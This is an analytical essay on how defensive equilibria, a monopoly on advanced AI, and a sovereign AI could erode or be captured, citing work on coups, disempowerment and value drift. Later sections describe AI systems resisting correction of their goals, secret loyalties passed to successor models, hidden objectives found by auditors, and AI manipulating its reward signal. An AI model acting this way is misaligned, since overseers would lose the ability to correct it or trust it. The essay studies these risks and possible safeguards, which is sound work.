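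The attacker could instead send self-steering projectiles. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, these would give the defender up to about 250,000 years of warning, and a defensive laser would only have to push them slightly off course. Invasion fleets would do even worse. According to Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), their basic weakness is that they have to slow down on arrival. They must carry fuel for braking, and more fuel to accelerate that fuel. Wiblin adds that their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years.

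He concludes that a civilisation would be extremely hard to destroy if it spread out, kept moving and watched for attacks. That takes upkeep too, and might mean giving up the most efficient ways of using a star's energy, since large fixed structures are the easiest targets. He also assumes that no weapon can set off a chain reaction, for example by making stars explode.

The analysis supports MacAskill's claim about star systems less strongly, because the defender's advantage comes largely from distance. The nearest star is about 4.2 light years away. A projectile travelling from there at 90 per cent of the speed of light would give the defender less than six months of warning, and the attacker's information would be about four years old instead of 2.5 million. Defence might still win at that range, but Wiblin's figures don't show that it would. Humanity today lives on one planet with a predictable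 orbit and has none of these advantages.

Someone would also have to settle space. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a short forum draft, points out that police forces, companies and armies might control the defensive AI systems, and that expanding into space may be outside their mandate. A hostile AI would have no such limit, so the defenders might have to expand and keep making discoveries to stay ahead.

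Even a permanent defensive advantage would have drawbacks. If a cruel regime settled a star system first, nobody could ever remove it. The advantage that makes the arrangement secure would also fix the original division of space, reducing optionality.

### Upkeep, and where one gap is enough

On Earth, most defences need regular work. If people stopped patching software, monitoring disease and maintaining shelters for a year, those defences would start to fail, though mountains and oceans would still get in an invader's way. *d/acc* divides defence into four areas, and each needs different upkeep.

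| Area | Continuing work | When one gap is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Finding and patching flaws, replacing old equipment, checking suppliers | Many systems share the same flaw, or one vulnerable system controls something very dangerous |
| Biological | Monitoring wastewater, filtering air, keeping vaccine factories ready | An infection can spread from one unprotected place faster than other places can respond |
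| Physical | Maintaining shelters, interceptors and scattered supplies of food and power | One weapon can destroy the whole target, as a nuclear warhead can destroy a city |
| Information | Checking sources, correcting false claims, securing official channels | One forged message can cause something irreversible, such as a missile launch |

Biology is probably the hardest of the four. An infectious disease can spread from the least protected country to all the others, whereas a hacker who gets into one hospital has not broken into the rest. A rich country could pay for its own air filters and still depend on a poor country's ability to spot an outbreak.

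Paying for the upkeep of defences is difficult because they look unnecessary when they work. After ten years without a pandemic, a finance minister can save money by closing a vaccine factory and will probably have left office before anyone needs it. *d/acc* suggests making owners of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to keep it secure even in quiet years.

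Inventors would also have to keep choosing defensive technologies. *reply to vitalik on d acc* argues that this requires a culture that gives social approval to people who build the right things, and that the culture would have to outlive everyone who now supports it. Religions, markets and democracy have lasted for centuries in this way, but the reply leaves open whether people in 2200 would still follow Buterin's criteria if they had incentives not to.

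Buterin similarly argues against slowing technology down, saying that restraint is unstable because whoever cheats most will get ahead. His own proposal, d/acc, has the same problem. A company that builds only defensive products gives up some of the market to less restrained competitors, and a government that avoids offensive weapons may fall behind one that builds them. D/acc has an advantage over a general slowdown because defensive products can be profitable in themselves, but it still needs restraint wherever the dangerous version offers a greater advantage.

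### AI attackers in 2026

Researchers can measure AI's effect most directly in cyber security. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that recent models were doing better on its cyber tasks than expected from the earlier trend.

These results are good evidence that AI is making some attacks easier. They are much weaker evidence about who will have the advantage in ten years, because they don't measure how many flaws defenders with the same models would find and fix first. If Garfinkel and Dafoe are right, attackers gain at first even when defenders eventually win, so a few years of gains by attackers would be consistent with either side winning.

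Better evidence would include how fast defenders remove flaws compared with how fast programmers add them, how many flaws attackers and defenders both find, and how long owners take to install a fix. A hospital may run the old version for years even if the software company repairs the flaw in a day.

### What happens after a breakthrough

A defence-dominant world would probably start to decay in a quiet period, when governments have let some of their defences run down. A new technology then makes one kind of attack much easier. The technology may well come from useful work, since a tool for designing medicines can also help someone design a toxin. Someone uses it in a successful attack, and other groups learn that it works.

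The outcome depends largely on how quickly defenders recover. They might patch software within weeks, but a new vaccine usually takes months to reach most people, and rebuilding a city's water or power supply to withstand attack takes years. If the defence arrives before many others have copied the attack, the disturbance shrinks. Otherwise, governments start seeking other protection, including offensive weapons of their own.

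The transition from defence dominance to offence dominance could be worse than either extreme. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to keep the peace. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less costly. They do worst in between, where they need expensive armies to deter each other and any war is large. A world that was slowly losing its defensive advantage would pass through this middle range.

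The model concerns wars between states, so its mild conclusions about strong offence don't carry over to weapons that could kill most of humanity. But it suggests that a partial loss of defence could cause an arms race, which would produce more offensive technology. The world might then become a balance of power maintained by threats of sabotage or retaliation.

### Losing influence without an attack

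People could also lose control of a defence-dominant world without anyone attacking them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human beings. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions have less reason to respond to people. This could happen without any AI seizing power, through many decisions to replace people that may each be sensible for whoever makes them.

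People might not become poorer. As an invented example, suppose wages make up 60 per cent of all income and grow by 1 per cent a year, while other income, mostly from AI, grows by 10 per cent. After thirty years wages would be about a third higher, but they would make up only about 10 per cent of income. A government that once depended on taxing workers could then raise nearly all its money from companies that run AI.

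Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that he doubts this would happen if developers could make each AI do what its users intend at little extra cost. People could then ask loyal AI systems to look after their interests and warn them if they were losing influence. People could also still vote, and some would own shares in the companies.

This reply is strongest for people who own a lot or live in democracies that work well. It is less reassuring for everyone else, because they may be unable to act on a warning. A worker might know how she was losing influence and still be unable to stop her employer, or her employer's competitors, from replacing her. Votes and shares also depend on courts and governments continuing to honour them.

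Strong defences would not help, since there would be no attack to repel. They might even make the loss harder to reverse, because they would protect the new owners of wealth and power from everyone else. Buterin proposes building AI as a tool that extends human abilities, and eventually linking people closely with machines. That could keep humans involved, but only if it didn't make them slower than competitors who let AI decide alone.

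### Voters who would rather prevent attacks

A defence-dominant world could also end because its citizens disliked living in it. David Matolcsi asked a prominent AI safety researcher how superintelligent AI would protect people from biological weapons. The researcher first suggested that people might have to live for a while in large, comfortable bunkers. When Matolcsi objected that voters wouldn't like that, the researcher suggested injecting everyone with tiny robots that fight disease.

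Matolcsi doubts that voters would accept either. If their government told them they needed injections because Eritrea might build a biological weapon, they would ask why it couldn't stop Eritrea instead. He expects the leading countries to choose prevention, using AI to watch for dangerous weapons everywhere and using force against governments that refuse to cooperate.

Less intrusive defences might avoid this. Better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in the air would place very little burden on anyone, and Buterin's 2042 scenario relies mostly on such measures. But they might not stop every engineered disease, and a single serious failure could persuade voters that prevention was the only safe policy.

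Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with his urn analogy. He thinks a general solution to a weapon that is easy to make and impossible to defend against would need real-time worldwide surveillance, in some cases set up before the weapon is invented. Partial measures could cover particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own machines.

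Buterin objects that the central authority is often itself a source of danger. He points out that governments paid for risky virus research that may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air.

A switch to prevention would be an endorsed change if voters in every country chose it after a fair debate and could have kept their defences instead. It would be closer to decay if they chose it in a panic because the defences had already failed, or if a few powerful countries imposed it on the rest. Either way, the inspectors would need access to every laboratory and data centre in the world, and enough force to overrule any government that kept them out. An agency with that much power could easily stop everyone else from building advanced AI as well.

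## A monopoly on advanced AI: how it can be captured

A monopoly on advanced AI could fail because outsiders build advanced AI of their own or because someone inside captures it. A captured monopoly would keep its name and powers. It might last longer than before, because a ruler who answered to nobody could devote as many resources as he liked to staying in control.

### Could outsiders break it?

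*AGI and Lock-in* argues that outsiders probably could not break a monopoly that had become a "dominant institution", with uncontested military and economic power and the ability to make any number of loyal AI systems. Those systems could do all the work the institution needed, from commanding its army to generating its electricity, so a general strike would not harm it. Its opponents would have to attack, and almost everywhere at once, because the institution could keep copies of its AI systems and records all over the world.

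The institution could also assign a loyal AI to watch each person. At 2022 prices this would have cost several times the world's annual output, but the argument assumes that AI systems will become far more numerous than people. If there were 1,000 AI workers for every human (an invented figure), constant surveillance would occupy only 0.1 per cent of them. The institution would probably need even fewer, because it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or escaping to parts of space it didn't control. It might not have to censor anyone, since people with rebellious ideas could not act on them.

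There are exceptions. A loyal AI might not understand what a more capable AI was doing, so the institution would have to keep the best AI for itself or ban anything better. The institution might also be vulnerable to a worldwide hack. Aliens might be stronger than the institution, though *AGI and Lock-in* predicts no contact for billions of years.

Natural disasters would be less of a threat. A pandemic can't infect computers, and an AI-run institution with nuclear power could keep working if volcanic dust blocked the sun for several years. But the monopoly could then outlive the people its founders wanted to protect.

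### The American nuclear monopoly

A new monopoly might lose its secrets before it became dominant. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. In 1948 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have one by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested theirs on 29 August 1949.

That bomb closely copied the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given the design to Soviet agents, and a younger colleague, Theodore Hall, had separately passed on secrets. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors, and their own physicists would probably have worked out the rest eventually.

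Stealing an AI could save a rival much more time than stealing the atomic bomb's design saved the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets drawings, but they had to make their own plutonium, whereas someone who copied an AI's files would have the trained system itself. The rival would still need chips to run it, so a monopoly would be harder to break if its holder also controlled the chip factories.

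The nuclear case is less informative about a monopoly that enforces its position. The United States had only about ten bombs in mid-1946, and it never used them to impose disarmament, although Bertrand Russell had suggested doing so. Instead it proposed international control of atomic energy through the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. An AI monopoly might also start out ahead of its rivals but not yet able to stop them. If it had a three-year lead and spies reduced that by two years, it would have one year left to become dominant.

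The monopoly could reduce the risk of spying by employing fewer people. Suppose 1,000 people know its secrets, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them in any year (another invented figure). The chance of at least one leak is about 63 per cent a year. With only 20 people, the chance is about 2 per cent. But anyone who could leak secrets to a rival could also warn the public about a plot, so a smaller staff would make the monopoly easier to capture from within.

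### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, taxpayers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers avoided using force. The 190 members who got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before morning.

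Taxpayers can restrain a ruler too. Charles I of England governed without a parliament for eleven years, but he had to call one in 1640 because he needed money for a war with the Scots. A ruler whose income came from AI-run companies would have less reason to bargain.

Officials matter because a ruler can't watch everyone himself. Samuel Hammond's second essay on AI and the state for the Foundation for American Innovation cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that the American federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and the telegraph made distant officials easier to monitor. Where monitoring was hard, the state stayed small and relied on personal trust. AI could make monitoring much easier, and it could also replace the officials. Bullock and colleagues list automating discretionary decisions as one way AI could upset the balance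 between state power and individual liberty. An obedient AI would carry out a cruel order that an official with discretion could delay or soften.

Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each with a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the coup needs only 20 people, that chance rises to about 82 per cent.

This calculation treats people's decisions as independent, although soldiers often wait to see what others do. Copies of the same AI would be even less independent. A million of them might all obey an illegal order or all refuse it. If they had learned to refuse, they could be a better safeguard than a human army, because nobody could bribe them or threaten their families. Whether they would refuse depends largely on who trains them and who can change that training later.

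### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three risk factors that could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The first is AI loyal to an institution's leader rather than to the institution or the law. The second is secret loyalty, where an AI appears to serve its users but would side with someone else at a decisive moment. The third is exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at what a coup requires, such as planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design.

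These factors could lead to a coup in several ways. A head of government might replace soldiers with AI systems that obey only him, then order them to ignore the courts. The head of an AI company might tell its AI systems to make their successors secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, and eventually an army would buy AI systems that would turn against it. A group might use AI to build its own weapons, without needing anyone else's army. An elected leader might gradually weaken the legislature and the press, using AI that his opponents lack, until he could no longer lose an election.

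A monopoly has the third risk factor by definition, since its purpose is to deny the best AI to everyone else. Progress in alignment could also worsen the first. An AI that reliably did what its operators wanted would be less likely to pursue goals that nobody chose, but more useful to an operator planning a coup.

A country could make some of these coups much harder by keeping human soldiers and officials in important roles. A monopoly that had to find and stop secret AI projects worldwide would be under pressure to replace them with AI, because human police might be too slow.

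### Who would end up in charge

A person who captured the monopoly would probably not be typical of humanity. Will MacAskill argues in an essay for Forethought that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. He therefore thinks a global dictator would be more likely than an average person with the same power to produce an extremely bad outcome, such as torturing enemies for entertainment.

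This is plausible for someone who has to fight for power. It is less clear for someone who seized control only after a committee chose them to run an agency. But jobs with enormous power tend to attract people who want it, so the committee's candidates would probably want power more than most people do.

Even a fairly decent ruler might get worse in office. MacAskill points out that moral progress often depends on open debate, where people have to defend their views against opposing arguments. A dictator could avoid ever hearing such arguments. He might also believe it was his duty to stay, since stepping down could let somebody worse take over.

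MacAskill adds that a world government or a single dominant country could last unusually long even without a dictator, because it would have no outside competition. A national government that treats people badly may lose workers and investment to its neighbours, and its citizens can see that life is better elsewhere. Under a worldwide monopoly, citizens would have nothing to compare their lives with.

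A dictator's subjects might not object to his rule. MacAskill expects that most beings in such a world would be AI systems, and that their designers could choose what the systems wanted. The dictator could fill the world with subjects who sincerely approved of him, and he would not need to spy on them if he knew they would never rebel.

### How governments have ended

Past governments provide some evidence about how often people capture institutions and how long they keep control of them. *How Democracies Prevail* (Boese et al., 2021) counts 59 episodes of substantial democratic decline since 1993, which led to the breakdown of 36 democracies. If there were about 90 democracies in a typical year, roughly 1.5 per cent of them broke down each year. An institution that faced that risk every year would have about a 1 per cent chance of lasting 300 years.

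Democracies seldom stop a decline once it has begun. Boese and colleagues found that only about one in five declining democracies avoided breakdown. The 2025 report of the V-Dem Institute, which rates governments around the world, lists 45 countries that were becoming more autocratic. Of these, 27 were democracies when the decline started, and only nine still were at the end of 2024.

Autocracies have usually not lasted long. The political scientist Barbara Geddes found in 1999 that military regimes had lasted about nine years on average, regimes built around one person about fifteen, and single-party regimes more than twenty. These averages imply yearly failure rates of about 11 per cent, 7 per cent and under 5 per cent. But about half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another, according to Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014),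 which covers 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010.

How dictators fall may matter more here than how often they do. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

| How the leader lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
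| Public pressure for democracy | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Coups, uprisings and public pressure account for 267 of the 303. All three depend on people whose cooperation the ruler needs or whom his soldiers won't shoot. A ruler with loyal AI soldiers might have little to fear from these, and a worldwide monopoly would have no foreign enemies to invade it. That leaves assassination, which surveillance would make harder.

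So the figures for autocracies probably overstate how quickly a captured monopoly would fall. The figures for democracies may understate the risk of capture, because most of those democracies had human armies that could refuse orders. But the founders of a monopoly could give it stronger safeguards than most countries have. None of the governments in these datasets had a monopoly on advanced AI, so the 1.5 per cent rate is only a starting point.

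### Testing the proposed safeguards

In 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, warned Elon Musk that a proposed structure for the company could give him absolute control over AGI. They wanted to "create some other structure". The political economist Andy Hall asks what that structure would look like in a piece carried by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). He thinks the best guide is the long study of constitutional design, from Polybius to Madison and modern political economists.

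Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, test it for secret loyalties, protect it from tampering, and share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. They advise against a single centralised AI project unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

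Some of these safeguards conflict with a monopoly, which has no competitor to buy AI from. But a monopoly could let courts, legislators and opposition parties use its best systems without letting them build their own. That access would give them some chance of recognising a plot planned with the help of AI.

Dividing control can greatly reduce the risk that someone seizes power. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose a different director runs the monopoly for each five-year term, and one director in twenty would seize power given the chance. Twenty directors would serve in a century, and the chance that at least one seized power would be about 64 per cent. If it instead took three members of a five-member board, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of joining in, the risk would be about 0.1 per cent per term and 2 per cent over the century. But most of the benefit would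 disappear if one government appointed all five members, or if they all depended on the same AI for advice.

Outside auditors face a similar problem. If three auditors each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a secret loyalty, and they work independently, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. If they use the same AI to search for it, they may all miss it one time in ten.

Auditors also need enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. This result is encouraging for audits with full access, but the teams knew that the model had a hidden objective. Auditors of a monopoly wouldn't know that,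 and might face an AI more capable than they are.

Another safeguard would be to make AI loyal to the law rather than to any person. MacAskill imagines training an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, with every military and police AI deferring to it in disputes. These systems would refuse an official's order to arrest the legislature.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI able to detect and punish every offence could suppress civil disobedience and obstruct attempts to reform the law. Such an AI could also give whoever controlled it unprecedented legal power. The law can also be captured. In March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The government had already arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. An AI that checked only the number of votes would have enforced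 the Act. An AI with the authority to reject the Act as illegitimate would be making its own political judgements, and if nobody could overrule them, it would be a sovereign AI.

The Enabling Act also shows how weak an expiry date can be as a limit on power. It was due to lapse after four years, but a parliament that Hitler controlled renewed it twice, and he extended it himself in 1943. Expiry dates can fail in democracies too. Sixteen surveillance powers in the American Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lasted until 2020.

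An expiry date would be more reliable if the AI physically stopped working without a renewal. Vitalik Buterin has proposed chips that would need weekly signatures to keep running. These would make it harder for a director to stay on by ignoring a deadline, unless he could replace the chips or control the signatories.

### The bounded leviathan

The human-controlled "bounded leviathan" appears as "a constrained AI Leviathan" in the third of Hammond's essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, and he leaves the details for a later essay. His subject there is how national institutions could adapt to AI and strike a new balance between centralisation and decentralisation. A serious objection to applying the idea to a worldwide monopoly is that whoever can correct the AI may also be able to corrupt it, so every human override is a point where it could be captured.

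This is true, but some overrides are much more useful to a captor than others. Suppose each of five overseers has a 5 per cent chance, in any term, of giving in to bribery, threats or deception. If any one of them could give the AI new orders, a captor would have a 23 per cent chance of being able to redirect it. If three had to agree, the chance would be about 0.1 per cent, as with the board.

The power to stop the AI can be shared more widely than the power to change its purpose. If any one overseer could pause the AI for a month, a captor would still have a 23 per cent chance of being able to use the pause. But a month would not help him much if a forbidden project took three years to become dangerous. The rules could let one overseer order a short pause, require three to extend it, and require all five to change the AI's purpose. They would also have to limit repeated pauses, or one captured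 overseer could keep enforcement switched off.

If changing the AI's purpose required all five members to agree, there would be a 23 per cent chance in any term that a captured member could block a necessary correction. A lower threshold would make mistakes easier to correct, but it would also make the AI easier to capture. No voting rule removes both problems, though a good one can make them much smaller than they would be under a single director.

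Formal powers also have to work in practice. Hammond expects slow-moving governments to hand more and more of their work to private companies, until the American federal government is little more than a collection of contracts. If overseers could pause the AI only by asking the company that maintained it, the company would have the actual power to pause it.

### How capture would probably happen

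A monopoly would probably start to decay during an emergency. For example, if somebody steals one of its models, the board might give the director temporary power to act without a vote, then renew that power after he catches the thief because other thieves may be planning the same thing. In the first of his essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond gives the precedent of American security measures introduced after the attacks of September 2001. Many remained after the fear of terrorism had faded, and the government later used some of them against domestic threats.

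The director then replaces many of the human staff with AI, which is faster and less likely to leak. The auditors begin to use the monopoly's own AI because nobody else's is good enough to inspect it. After a dispute about who may give orders in a crisis, engineers update the enforcement systems to obey the director's office. Each change has a reasonable justification, but it also removes somebody who might have objected to the next one. By the time a director refuses to leave, there may be nobody who can make him or, in terms of the repeated game, punish him for cheating.

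The monopoly therefore sustains itself best against outsiders and least well against its own leaders, because its safeguards need continual upkeep and the leaders have the most to gain by neglecting them.

### Could a captured monopoly reform itself?

Capture might not be permanent. MacAskill accepts that a global dictator might later cede power or reflect seriously on his values. An institution strong enough to prevent any revolution could still allow endorsed changes, such as those made by voting. A dictator with no rivals and immense wealth could give everyone a comfortable life while giving up little himself.

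Some autocracies have reformed from within. In Taiwan, President Chiang Ching-kuo ended thirty-eight years of martial law in 1987. In Spain, Franco's chosen successor, King Juan Carlos, helped establish democracy after Franco died in 1975. But both countries had opposition movements and depended on good relations with democracies. A ruler who had captured a worldwide monopoly would face much less pressure to reform.

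Recovery from democratic decline is also fairly common. In *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), Marina Nord and colleagues found that 52 per cent of episodes of growing autocracy since 1900 had turned around, and 73 per cent in the last thirty years. This is compatible with Boese and colleagues' finding that few declining democracies avoid breakdown, because a country can lose its democracy and regain it a few years later. Such recoveries usually need voters, judges, protesters or foreign governments that still have some power, and under a captured monopoly these groups might have none.

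The chance of reform would also depend on how quickly the ruler entrenched himself. If he had a constant 1 per cent chance each year of giving up power, he would have about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a century, and would almost certainly do so eventually. If the annual chance instead halved every decade as he silenced critics and surrounded himself with loyal AI, he would have only about an 18 per cent chance of ever giving up power, and about three-quarters of that chance would fall in the first twenty years.

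A sovereign AI would leave no human ruler who might relent, so its own values would have to be good and stay that way.

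## A sovereign AI: whether its values can drift

A sovereign AI has no director to bribe and no treaty partners who might cheat. If it can hold off outside challengers, as a dominant monopoly probably could, only the AI can change how it rules. The end state therefore lasts only as long as the AI keeps the values its builders gave it.

### Why an AI would protect its goals

Suppose an AI's goal is to prevent wars, and an engineer proposes that it promote trade instead. The AI can predict that with the new goal it would tolerate some wars. It judges the proposal by its current goal, so it objects. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, because an agent that stops caring about something will probably do less to bring it about.

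In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving AI systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions, which score each outcome by its desirability. He expected almost all such systems to protect these functions from modification. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

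Nick Bostrom calls an agent's tendency to preserve its final goals "goal-content integrity". He treats it as one case of a general rule, which an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies sets out. Nearly all agents are likely to pursue anything that would help agents achieve their final goals, whatever those goals are and in a wide range of environments.

A sovereign AI that considered abandoning its values would judge the results by its current values, so it would expect to lose. In the repeated game, this would make the temptation to defect, T, smaller than the reward for cooperating, R.

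Omohundro allows that some exceptional systems would want to change their goals. For example, an AI facing a blackmailer might do better by rewriting itself so that it could never give in, provided the blackmailer could verify the change. This could matter in a balance of power, but a sovereign AI without rivals would face few blackmailers.

If the builders left something important out of the AI's values, the same drive would give the AI as much reason to resist the correction as to resist sabotage. The AI might also fail to keep its values despite wanting to, just as a new official may intend to stay honest but lose the habit after twenty years in a corrupt office.

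### Copying values without errors

Storing values is easier than working out how they apply to new cases. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that the people who wrote the Bible have influenced today's world more than people who lived before writing, but nobody can ask them about a dilemma they never discussed. An institution could instead store an entire AI that had spent a long time going through difficult cases with the institution's founders, and later generations could start it up and ask it about new ones.

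Computer memory occasionally fails, so the institution would keep several copies and correct each one by majority vote. Suppose it compares the copies once a year, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in that time (an invented rate). With three copies, the chance that a given bit flips in at least two of them, making the majority wrong, is about 3 in a trillion per year. With nine copies of an AI that takes up 10¹⁵ bits, the chance that the majority is ever wrong about even one bit in a billion years is about 1 in 8,000.

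More efficient methods exist. The noisy-channel theorem, a basic result in information theory, implies that a modest, fixed proportion of extra storage can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes, provided the message is long enough.

Computation is harder to protect than storage, because a mistake in one step becomes an input to the next. The simplest remedy is to run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. Suppose m machines perform each step, and the chance that the majority gets it wrong is about c⁻ᵐ, where c is some number above 1. A computation of w steps then contains about w × c⁻ᵐ errors on average. To keep this below a small number ε, the institution needs

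m ≥ log(w/ε) / log c.

The number of machines per step, m, therefore grows with the logarithm of w, and the total work, m × w, grows in proportion to w log w. John von Neumann published an early version of this result in 1952.

Very long computations are practical because the number of machines needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. If each extra machine made an error ten times less likely, and the institution accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance of any error, a computation of a trillion steps would need 15 machines per step. A computation a trillion times longer would need 27 per step.

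These methods assume that the machines fail independently. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would have to keep copies far apart. The methods also require digital information, because a majority vote needs answers that can match exactly. Almost all AI systems are already digital.

### What error correction leaves out

Error correction ensures that computers store data and run programs correctly, but it does not control how a program changes as it learns. Suppose an AI has governed for a century, and nine vaults hold perfect copies of the original version. Comparing the working version with a copy would reveal billions of differences, most of them knowledge that the working version needs. Some could be changes in its values that came about through learning, without any machine error.

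This problem would mostly disappear if the AI kept its goals in a separate file, since the institution could protect the file and let everything else change. *AGI and Lock-in* says this design may be possible. But the only general intelligence we know is human, and people seem to store their values as a mixture of intuitions, habits and rules of thumb.

Human values also change with hunger, age and social pressure. People probably evolved this way because different goals were useful in different conditions. Designers who understood how training shapes an AI's goals could leave out many of these causes, but not learning, because an AI that never learned would soon be unable to govern.

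Current language models don't appear to keep their values in a separate list that they consult. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) compared four models' answers to multiple-choice questions with their behaviour when they faced equivalent dilemmas in practical tasks. The same model could show very different values in the two settings. Some of the gap may come from the tests, but a model that consulted a single list should have been more consistent.

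### When a concept no longer fits the world

An AI's values refer to things in the world, and the AI may learn that those things don't exist in the form it assumed. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) called this an "ontological crisis" (an agent's ontology is its model of what exists). He gives the example of an AI that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the AI then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear in its model at all, it no longer has a clear way to tell which states of the world satisfy its goal.

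His worked example is much simpler. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc's method looks for the translation between the two models that lets each best predict what the agent would see and where it would move in the other. Each new cell then takes its value from the old cell or cells it matches. In the best of ten runs, the new end cells matched the old end cells. The new second and fourth cells matched the old second and third, and the new middle cell matched those two old cells about equally. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and the other cells stayed at 0, so the goal survived.

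If the agent's goal had instead been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would have given that cell a value of 1 and the new middle cell a value of about 0.5, even though the original goal didn't include the middle cell. De Blanc's program also produced different translations from different random starting points, so two copies of an AI might interpret the same goal differently after the same discovery.

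De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also considers defining goals by the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, which would still exist whatever the agent learned about physics. He rejects this because the signal only stands in for what the designers want, and the agent might manipulate it. A sovereign AI that manipulated its signal would have no superior to stop it.

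A sovereign AI would probably face harder cases than a longer corridor. Suppose its builders told it to protect people and respect their votes, and a century later someone makes a million digital copies of his own mind. If the AI counts each copy as a person, he can win elections by himself, but if it counts none of them, it may let him delete a million beings that can suffer. The nine vaults would preserve the builders' definition of "person" exactly, but the builders never had to decide whether it included copies.

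### Successors and diverging copies

A sovereign AI would also have to decide when to replace itself with a better design. Even if it wanted to preserve its goals, it would accept some risk of losing them. Suppose a new design would be 10 per cent more effective but had a 5 per cent chance of pursuing different goals, an outcome worth nothing to the present AI. By the AI's current values, the expected value of switching is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 times that of staying the same, so it switches. After twenty such upgrades, the chance that the original goals survive is about 36 per cent, even though each upgrade was a sensible gamble by the standards of the AI that made it.

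These numbers are invented. An AI that mainly wanted to prevent catastrophes might be more cautious, because a 10 per cent gain in effectiveness would be worth little if it already prevented nearly all of them.

The AI could reduce the risk by testing each successor. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such tests work best when the testers are at least as capable as the system they are testing, because they can then notice any clue that would reveal the test to that system and can recognise harmful actions. They would lose this advantage with a stronger successor. The AI could make each successor only slightly stronger and have many fast testers examine it together, but it is uncertain whether many weaker systems could reliably check a stronger one.

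Copies of the same design could also diverge as they learned different things. Error correction would remove the random copying errors that biological evolution depends on, but not differences in experience. If some copies became keener to expand and received more computers as a result, their share would grow. If one copy in a million had values that made its kind multiply 1 per cent a year faster than the rest, its descendants would make up half of all copies after about 1,400 years.

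A central authority could prevent this by deciding how many copies to run without rewarding those that expand fastest. It would have more difficulty controlling settlements in other star systems, where messages take years to arrive. Finnveden and his co-authors think distant settlements could still keep the same values if each began with stable ones. The settlements could also carry an agreed procedure for resolving any differences if they met again.

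### Resets, votes and a central interpreter

To guard against drift, an AI-run institution could have less experienced copies of the AI supervise the rest. *AGI and Lock-in* also suggests starting a fresh copy of the original AI for unfamiliar or especially important decisions. Systems doing routine work could return to a well-tested state every day.

A fresh copy would need a briefing, which could influence its decision. An AI stored in 2050, for example, would have to learn a great deal before settling a dispute in 2450. The paper proposes briefing several copies in different ways, letting some advise on how to brief the others, and having them all discuss the decision.

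The copies could also vote. Suppose five copies each have a 1 per cent chance of having drifted on some question, and they drift independently. At least three must be wrong for the majority to be wrong, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

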